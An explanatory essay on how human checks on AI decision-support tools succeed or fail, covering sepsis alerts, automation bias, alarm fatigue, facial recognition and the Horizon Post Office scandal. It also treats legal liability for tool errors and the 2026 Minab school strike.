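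Such reports can't supply an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported or how often staff used the tool without trouble. An increase in reports may mean that the tool has got worse, or just that more people have heard of the reporting scheme. Reports are better for identifying kinds of failure, which the hospital can then look for systematically in its own records.

They also pick up false alarms far more easily than misses, because when an alert fails to sound, the patient may seem to have fallen ill quickly. To find misses, a hospital has to start from the patients who turned out to have sepsis and check how many the tool flagged, as Wong and colleagues did in Michigan.

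## What a human check adds, and where it fails

Most institutions put a person, such as a nurse, a pilot or a police officer, between a decision-support tool's alarm and the action, and count on that person to catch the tool's mistakes. The best argument for using a tool that is often wrong is that it can also catch the person's mistakes.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this argument about laboratory safety. Yujun Zhou and colleagues had tested language models on LabSafety Bench, a set of questions about dangers in scientific laboratories. They judged the models unsafe to use there because none got above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that the models would be working alongside people, who are also fallible. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and a model misses 30%, a hazard gets past them only when both miss it:

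0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%

If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and a model catches 70%, together they would miss 6%, assuming their misses are independent. With a model that catches only 60%, they would miss 8%. A tired researcher on a night shift who misses half of all hazards would, with the 70% model, miss 15%.

### When both miss the same hazard

Engineers do the same calculation for two control channels in an aircraft, and both calculations assume that failures are independent. In the laboratory, this means the model must be as likely to spot a hazard the researcher has overlooked as any other. Radpour thinks this is roughly true of a model that only advises, because software doesn't get tired or grow used to a broken fume hood. But some hazards are hard for anyone to spot, such as an invisible build-up of static electricity, and a model that learned about laboratories from people's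 writing may well miss the same hazards people do.

Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case but doesn't calculate their effect. If a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, then

share missed by both = a × b + r × √[a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b)]

The square root is 0.183 for the researcher and the model. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15%.

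| Correlation between misses | Hazards missed by both | Share of the researcher's misses that the model catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 24% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 0% |

The model detects 70% of all hazards in every row, but the number it detects among those the researcher has missed varies. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure this, so a laboratory that wants to use the model as a second check should test it on hazards its own staff have missed. Hospitals have the same problem. Doctors in Michigan had already identified most of the sepsis patients whom Epic's model flagged.

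The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning. If they act on only half, the pair misses 13% with independent errors and almost 18% with a correlation of 0.5, which is hardly better than having no model. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on people's willingness to act, but understates the effect of false alarms by treating them as mere "operational friction". Frequent false alarms are a large part of why people stop acting on correct ones.

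Zhou and colleagues were especially worried about models that design experiments or run equipment. Such a model can create a hazard that wouldn't otherwise have existed, and the researcher becomes the only check on it. Radpour's case is a good one for models that comment on a person's plan, but it doesn't apply to models that write the plan.

### Nurses and a red bar

An experiment with nurses found that a bad tool can be worse than no tool. Radpour's arithmetic doesn't allow for this, because in it, a person with a tool can never miss more than the person would have missed alone.

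Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) ran the experiment at Ohio State University and describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. They showed 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten past intensive care cases each. Participants saw each patient's vital signs and test results on a screen and rated their concern from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for a patient heading for an emergency and low for one who wasn't.

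Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, and with both. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

Neither the team's article nor the university's press release explains what these are percentages of, so the meaning of "over 100% worse" is unclear. If the researchers measured how far each rating was from the right answer, the errors roughly doubled. If they measured how much more concerned participants were about emergency patients than non-emergency patients, participants became equally concerned about both groups or more concerned about the non-emergency patients. Either way, very bad predictions worsened performance by nearly twice as much as very good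 ones improved it.

When the algorithm gave a misleading prediction on a case that people found easy, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Pairing them with the algorithm had looked promising because it did poorly on cases that people found easy. But its mistakes replaced correct judgments that participants would otherwise have made, an effect that no formula for two independent checks accounts for.

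The notes barely helped, even when the data they highlighted contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo says "swept everything else away" (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Morey and colleagues' follow-up analysis suggests that participants couldn't reliably tell a good prediction from a bad one, and the researchers don't attribute the result to laziness.

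The experiment is limited as evidence about hospitals because most participants were undergraduates, and a nurse on a real ward can walk over and look at the patient. The percentages also come from the algorithm's best and worst cases, so they don't show whether the tool would help or harm over an ordinary month. If very bad predictions were rare enough, it would help on average. Morey and colleagues object to relying on averages because many small gains can hide one patient who dies after a nurse becomes less vigilant.

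### Better than people, worse than the best

The wider evidence on averages is more encouraging, though not entirely. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

In the meta-analysis that Radpour cites in support of redundancy, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. This supports the claim that AI usually helps people. But the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone, so the human and the AI together usually fail to make full use of the better one's abilities.

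The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. It did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations, when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for several tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
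|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had no basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

This is a serious problem for any policy that relies on a human check, because AI systems are now better than people at a growing number of tasks. In a trial published the same month as the meta-analysis, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted doctors, so the doctors who could consult it had access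 to much better answers and mostly failed to use them.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on the language people use about AI, describes a newer trial with a better outcome. Jack O'Sullivan and colleagues had nine general cardiologists assess 107 patients with suspected disease of the heart muscle, with or without help from an experimental medical language model. Specialists then reviewed the assessments and found clinically significant errors in 24% of those written without the model and 13% of those written with it.

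These results don't justify removing the person whenever the AI scores higher. The experiments used tasks that the AI could do from start to finish, with all the evidence on the screen. A doctor on a ward may know something the tool doesn't, such as that the blood sample came from the wrong patient. But the results mean that an institution can't assume a human check makes a tool safer. To find out, it has to compare the tool alone, the person alone and the two together.

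### Clinics in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, reports the largest field study of a language model checking clinicians' work. Staff at OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, wrote the paper together. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used an OpenAI model to read the clinician's notes during a visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to look at red alerts but still made every decision themselves.

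The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians were given the tool and others were not. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

These gains in real clinics are useful, but much smaller than Radpour's calculation would suggest. If a model caught 70% of a clinician's errors and the clinician acted on every warning, 70% of the errors would be prevented. Korom and colleagues also found that, to get the benefit, Penda had to coach its clinicians and encourage them to respond to the warnings.

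The effect on patients' recovery is less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a study needs very many patients to detect an effect on recovery.

All the clinicians who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care, but that is weak evidence by itself. Morey and colleagues point to a study by the AI evaluator METR in which software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The error counts in Nairobi are much better evidence, because they came from doctors who hadn't used the tool.

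### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

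| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the tool's suggestion was wrong, so a hospital relying on that group to catch the tool's errors would have missed most of them.

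Tajima (2026) reports in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* that Kücking and colleagues found something similar among 223 doctors and nurses who assessed skin damage around wounds. A correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, which would raise a clinician's chance of being right from 50% to 91%. An incorrect recommendation made clinicians less accurate, though those with more work experience were again harder to mislead. Morey and colleagues, however, say that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

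People would do better if they relied less on worse tools, but they often can't tell how good a tool is. Tajima reanalysed data from an experiment by Lu and Yin in which members of the public used a model to predict who would want a second date, with little feedback on whether the model was right. Participants agreed with the model 64% of the time if its accuracy was 50%, and 66% of the time if its accuracy was 80%. Some of that agreement was coincidence, because people would sometimes have given the same answer anyway. Still, the large difference in accuracy barely changed how often they agreed with the model. Nurses and police officers often get little feedback too, since they may never learn how a case turned out.

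Tajima used such data to estimate that a new nurse with a complex case needs a tool that is right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10%. The figure isn't a usable standard, as Tajima partly admits, because the data come from laypeople guessing about dates. The model also counts only the errors that people make by following the tool, so a nurse who ignored it completely would be counted as making no errors.

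A good decision-support tool is hard to check because its mistakes are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A person checking a system that is right 99 times in 100 is looking for errors that are just as rare.

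People may also lose the skill they need to check the tool. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Before the clinics introduced an AI that highlights growths in the bowel, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, in examinations without the AI, they found one in 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months. But if the AI caused the drop, the person's 20% miss rate in Radpour's sum would depend partly on how long they had been using the tool.

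### Ignoring the machine

The opposite failure is alarm fatigue, in which people hear so many false alarms that they stop responding. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, a set of recommendations from an international panel, warns of it in intensive care, where monitors sound for small changes in pulse, breathing and blood pressure. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), by Barbara Drew and colleagues, reports that the monitors on 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 alarms signalling abnormal heart rhythms that the researchers checked, 89% were false.

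In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software displayed reminders, for example that a patient was due for a test. Each additional reminder during a visit made a clinician 30% less likely to accept any given one. If that pattern held, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its starting level.

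Ignoring alarms is partly reasonable. A nurse who knows that nine in ten alarms are false may be right to finish washing and feeding another patient before responding, although the nurse can't know in advance which alarm is real.

This affects where to set the alarm. In the earlier hospital example, setting A flagged 90 ill patients and setting B only 70, but A raised more than three times as many alarms. If staff acted on 90% of B's alarms and only 60% of A's, they would treat 63 ill patients under B and 54 under A, so the more sensitive setting would help fewer patients. A hospital can find this out only by measuring how staff respond, which is another reason to test the staff and the tool together.

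Automation bias and alarm fatigue can affect the same person on the same shift, and both result in nobody checking the patient. A nurse who keeps silencing a monitor may also trust a dashboard that marks a patient "low risk". Morey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case like this, in which the dashboard has missed a pulse that has been rising for hours.

### Two checks on one face

British police defended a low alarm threshold for searches of the Police National Database by pointing to two human checks, first by a trained operator and then by an investigating officer.

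In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported that the second check on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of stored pictures, sometimes failed. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to the report as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Intelligence tells the police where to look, while evidence can be used to prove something, and a resemblance between two photographs proves very little. Other investigators knew the difference but didn't make enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took what the inspectors called "inappropriate investigative action".

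The inspectors' findings show that the two checks aren't independent. They give no error rates, only "some investigators" and "a small number of cases", and they don't show that wrongful arrests are common. Suppose 100,000 searches a year return only wrong faces, and each check lets through one wrong face in 20. If the checks are independent, 250 wrong people a year become suspects. If the investigator takes the operator's approval as proof, there is only one check, and 5,000 do.

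The first check is also weaker than it sounds, because the software picks out the faces that most resemble the one in the picture. When it is wrong, it gives the operator a lookalike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people using software that the Australian passport office used to look for fraud. Students who looked for an adult's face in the software's list of candidates made errors in more than half of their decisions, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Their advantage probably came from selection and serious training, since practice alone didn't help the passport officers.

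Poor images make both the software and the operator less accurate. The inspectors found users submitting blurred images and images with several faces. Police also failed to record some uses of the software, according to CaraComp, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Without records, a force can't work out how often its operators make mistakes, or correct those who make them often.

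Pete Fussey, the former reviewer of the Met's cameras, responded that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal requirement. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, said the police remained committed to responsible use. The inspectors asked for stronger national standards and a clearer law.

An officer who checks a facial recognition match by comparing the same two photographs adds little, because whatever caused the software's error can also mislead the officer. A check adds much more if it brings in new information, such as where the suspect's phone was at the time of the crime. Metropolitan Police officers got new information by talking to the people their live cameras flagged, and a short conversation cleared up most of the false alerts.

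### Changes that have helped

Institutions usually respond to these failures by showing users an explanation of the tool's output or a confidence level. Neither made a significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, and notes on the data barely helped the nurses in Ohio. There is better evidence for other changes.

One way to keep people from following a tool's wrong advice is to make them commit to a judgment before they see it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with volunteers who chose healthier ingredients for meals. People who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation. They also liked these versions least, so an institution that chooses a tool by asking staff which one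 they prefer may pick one whose mistakes they follow more often. AI Consult in Nairobi similarly commented on what the clinician had already written.

One way to make human checks work better is to interrupt people only for serious warnings. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two American hospitals in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009). Both had software that warned doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs, but only one sorted its warnings by severity. Doctors there followed all of the most serious warnings, against 34% at the other hospital. This was partly because the software didn't let them override those warnings. A rule like that would be dangerous if the warnings were often wrong. Doctors could override moderately serious warnings, and they followed 29% of them at the hospital that sorted its warnings and 10% at the other.

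Dividing a task between a person and an AI may work better than leaving it all to either one. In nearly all of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the AI and the person each did the whole task, and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. On average, the pairs in those three did better than the person or the AI alone, but three experiments were too few to rule out chance.

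A much larger trial has since supported the idea. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial included more than 100,000 women and used AI to sort the scans of half the women by risk, so that one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest risk. The AI also marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening found 338 cancers in this group and 262 in the other. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and the rate of false positives was almost the same.

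Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial team therefore also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, often ones that screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This showed that the AI system was no worse than two radiologists, but not that it was better. Here radiologists focus on the scans that the tool rates as higher risk, instead of checking tens of thousands of scans that are almost all normal.

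Where a check can't be redesigned, supervisors can add test cases so that reviewers see the errors they are meant to catch more often. Airport scanners sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary suitcase, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. A police force could do the same by adding known wrong matches to its operators' work. It would then have an error rate for each operator, which no British force has published.

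Hospitals could plant errors too, in a simulator rather than with live patients. Morey and colleagues want every tool for safety-critical work to go through such tests before use, with separate results for cases where the AI does well and cases where it does badly. They concede that this is slow and expensive compared with testing the software alone. They also warn against simply patching each fault that a test finds, because a patch can introduce new faults and no test finds them all. They argue that it is better to help staff notice when the tool has gone wrong and recover from it. The first principle in an early list of design principles from the same laboratory, described by Ohio State University, is that a machine should let people see where it misrepresents the world, even when it can't detect this itself. A sepsis alert might display the readings it used, so that a nurse could see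 that the blood pressure was taken six hours ago.

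## Who answers when the tool is wrong

When a sepsis alert and a nurse both miss a case, the patient's family will want to know who is to blame. The hospital may be at fault if it was unreasonable to use an alert that it knew would miss some cases. The staff and the alert's maker may separately be at fault if they did not do their jobs properly for this patient.

### Two patients, one miss rate

Suppose the hospital accepted a miss rate of 10% after careful tests. In a year with 200 cases of sepsis, it expects about 20 misses, and the alert misses 16.

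One of the 16 was a man whose blood results never reached the software. The link to the laboratory had failed two days earlier, and a technician had closed the fault message without reading it. Another of the 16 was a woman whose heart medicine kept her pulse slow, so her readings looked normal until shortly before she collapsed. The hospital had tested the alert on patients like her, staff had examined her as often as they should have, and nothing in her notes would have worried a good doctor.

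The hospital was negligent in the man's case even though it had four fewer misses that year than the 20 it expected. An error rate describes many cases together, so a low rate doesn't excuse ignoring a fault. In the woman's case nobody did anything wrong. The alert failed in a way that the hospital had foreseen and had good reason to accept, since more patients would have gone untreated without the alert.

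If the hospital had instead put the alert on a children's ward, where nobody had tested it, the hospital would be to blame for relying on it there, even if the nurses responded correctly to every alarm.

### Who controls what

| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Maker | Design, training data, published test results, warnings, updates |
| Institution | Which tool to buy, where to use it, the alarm threshold, staffing, training, maintenance |
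| Operator | The response to one alarm, with the time and information available |
| Regulator | Which tools may be sold, on what evidence, and when to withdraw them |

People should be held responsible for what they control, and the operator controls the least. A nurse can't change the tool's threshold or repair its link to the laboratory. English law partly reflects this, because an employer is liable for its staff's negligence in the course of their work. A patient's family would normally sue the hospital, though the nurse could still face a disciplinary hearing.

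Regulators seldom pay damages. English courts rarely hold a regulator liable to people harmed by a company it failed to stop, so it answers mainly to ministers, Parliament and the press. In the United States, a regulator's approval can protect the maker. The Supreme Court decided in *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008) that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market through a less strict review, which gives their makers much less protection.

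### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the family has to show that someone owed the patient a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused harm by doing so. Hospitals clearly owe their patients a duty, so the argument is usually about how much care was enough. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody on board to raise the alarm. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

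B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a daily test of the laboratory link costs £4,000 a year. Without the test, the link fails unnoticed once in two years, and one such failure in 20 costs a life, which the hospital values at £2 million. P × L is then 0.5 × 0.05 × £2 million, or £50,000 a year, so the hospital should pay for the test. English courts weigh the same things without the formula.

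Doctors in England have a defence to negligence if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what they did, provided that opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. But following common practice isn't always a defence. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A hospital can therefore be negligent for refusing an imperfect tool as well as for using one badly.

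Proving that carelessness caused the harm is often harder than proving the carelessness itself. Suppose the delay in the man's treatment raised his chance of dying from 25% to 40%, and he died. Of every 100 patients delayed in this way, 40 die, and 15 of those would have lived with prompt treatment. The probability that the delay killed him is therefore 15 ÷ 40, or about 38%. An English court requires more than 50%, so his family would lose. If the hospital made the same mistake with 100 such patients, about 15 would die because of it, and none of their families might be compensated.

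### Product liability

Under product liability, the injured person has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. It isn't obvious, though, that a tool is defective when it fails as often as its maker said it would.

English judges have disagreed about whether a product can be defective because of a risk that nobody could avoid. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the court held that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even though doctors knew that some donations carried the virus and at first had no way to detect it. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), about a hip implant that broke, another judge thought that no medical product is free of risk and that a court could consider whether the risk was avoidable. The second approach fits decision-support tools much better, because under the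 first, nearly every miss could make the maker liable, and few companies would sell a sepsis alert.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules it replaces. The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where a 1987 Act based on the 1985 rules remains in force.

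The new directive counts software as a product, apart from free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets considerable help. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court then presumes a defect if

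- the company fails to disclose that evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This presumption matters most for AI. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

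A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the product's purpose is to prevent harm, as with a sepsis alert, the court must consider any failure to prevent that harm. But it must also consider how the maker presented the product, including the instructions. If an alert's published miss rate is one in ten, a single miss would probably not prove a defect, but a true miss rate of six in ten probably would. The EU's Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in 2015, when it held that a pacemaker from a batch with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective without proof that the device itself was faulty.

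Under the directive, a maker also can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within the maker's control. A hospital counts as the manufacturer if it builds its own tool or substantially modifies a bought one without the maker's consent. If the maker tells hospitals to retrain the tool on their own patients' data, as Epic does with its sepsis model, the change is probably still within the maker's control.

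If a defective alert and a nurse's carelessness together harm a patient, the patient can claim full compensation from the alert's maker. The maker cannot exclude this liability by contract.

The directive has large gaps. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongful arrest or a rejected job application. A maker also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove that defence. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make negligence claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

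### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the people working with it can take the blame because they were nearest, even though they had only limited control over what happened. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the people Elish describes protect the system's reputation.

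One of Elish's examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They cut the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months before, and the reactor's manufacturer hadn't given other plants a clear warning.

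An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

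Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. But people are bad at watching for rare failures, and Uber had given one person that job for hours at a time. Elish's evidence consists of a few selected accidents, so it can't show how often operators take the blame. Companies are sometimes held responsible. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, while a jury acquitted the only individual prosecutors had charged.

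In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two faults. People mostly can't do what the policies ask, because of automation bias and because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms, since officials can say that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that person.

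European data protection law restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing, which gives organisations an incentive to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves the output. The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

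Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the proposal. This process would be slow for minor tools, but it is sensible for policing or welfare because people have overseen algorithms badly in experiments.

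The usual reply is that somebody still has to make the decision and answer for it. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* makes this case for the military, noting that US Army doctrine keeps commanders as the final authority for approving targets and acceptable levels of risk. The reply is correct but incomplete. If no one has the authority to refuse, no one can stop a mistake, and a court or an inquiry has nobody to question. But a person's approval of a decision doesn't show that they could have known it was wrong.

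Both sides could agree to make a named, more senior person accountable. Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager responsible for each main business area, and regulators can fine that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A hospital could name the executive who approved the sepsis alert, its threshold and the number of nurses on the ward. The executive would then be accountable for whether the checks could work, leaving the nurse accountable only for how she carried them out.

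### The Post Office and its computer

Subpostmasters, most of them self-employed, run local branches of the British Post Office. From 1999 they did their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Horizon often reported cash shortfalls at branches. The Post Office told subpostmasters to cover them and prosecuted many who couldn't. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures, about 700 of them in cases that the Post Office brought itself.

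A 1984 law required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this impractical as computers became more complex, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. The courts went back to the older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. That presumption was reasonable for a traffic light, which usually fails in ways people can see, but it suited the Post Office's Horizon accounting system badly because a subpostmaster could see a wrong total but not what had caused it.

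Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, where Horizon showed about £74,000 missing. Her defence asked repeatedly for the system's records and got only part of them. Shortly before her trial in 2010, staff at the Post Office and Fujitsu had discussed a bug that affected about 60 branches, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

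The prosecutions could have been unsafe even if Horizon's overall error rate was low. Suppose it reported a large false shortfall in one branch account out of 10,000 each month. With 14,000 branches, that makes about 17 a year. If 17 subpostmasters a year also stole large sums, about half of the large shortfalls Horizon reported would be false. A court therefore needed to know how often Horizon was wrong when it reported a large shortfall, because its error rate across all accounts would still be close to zero. Face-matching cameras have the same problem with rare cases.

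Alan Bates and 554 others sued. In December 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs could and did cause shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving about £20,000 for each claimant. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in 2024. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. The following month the public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

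The legal presumption that computers work correctly was only partly to blame for the wrongful convictions of subpostmasters. The Post Office also failed in its duty to disclose evidence that helped the defence. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, so no court examined the software in their cases. But the presumption left defendants to find evidence of a fault, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. The EU's new liability directive instead presumes a defect when the company withholds its records.

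The presumption was still the law in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it. The ministry suggested excluding routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, from any change. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Paul Marshall and Bev Littlewood, had already proposed a workable replacement in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). The party relying on the computer would first disclose the system's known bugs, error reports and record of changes. It would have to prove that the system was reliable only if those documents gave reason for doubt. Most cases would not need an expert. Under this rule, Misra's lawyers would have learned about the bug.

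### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. Amnesty International USA reports 156 people killed, including 120 children. *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), from the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby group, gives at least 168, and senators' *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Civilian Harm* (2026) gives 175.

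The US military has confirmed that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped it sift through data in the campaign, according to a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say that Central Command, which ran the operation, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven, Palantir's targeting platform.

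The evidence about who was responsible for the school bombing comes from press reports of an unpublished inquiry. *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war*, a story from The Independent reposted by Newswav, reports that a preliminary Pentagon report found the United States had bombed the school unintentionally. It adds that AI's involvement is unconfirmed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

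Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played, if any. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says that humans make the final decisions on targets. The Jerusalem Post's *Senators demand Pentagon release Iran school strike investigation findings* reports that Iranian officials call the strike a war crime, while the United States says it never intentionally targets civilians.

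Who is at fault depends on which of the reported causes are true. If a database still listed the building as military, whoever maintained the database failed. If Maven put the school on a target list despite newer evidence, the tool and whoever tested it are partly at fault. If an officer approved the strike without checking, or ignored a warning, the officer failed. All three could be true at once, and each party could then truthfully say that another made a mistake.

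*Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that if the military used Maven here, false data could have led it to classify the school as a military target. Journalists later identified the building as civilian from public sources, so the military could probably have done so too. The post objects to calling the strike a "human error", because the phrase draws attention to the last person in the process and away from the rest of it.

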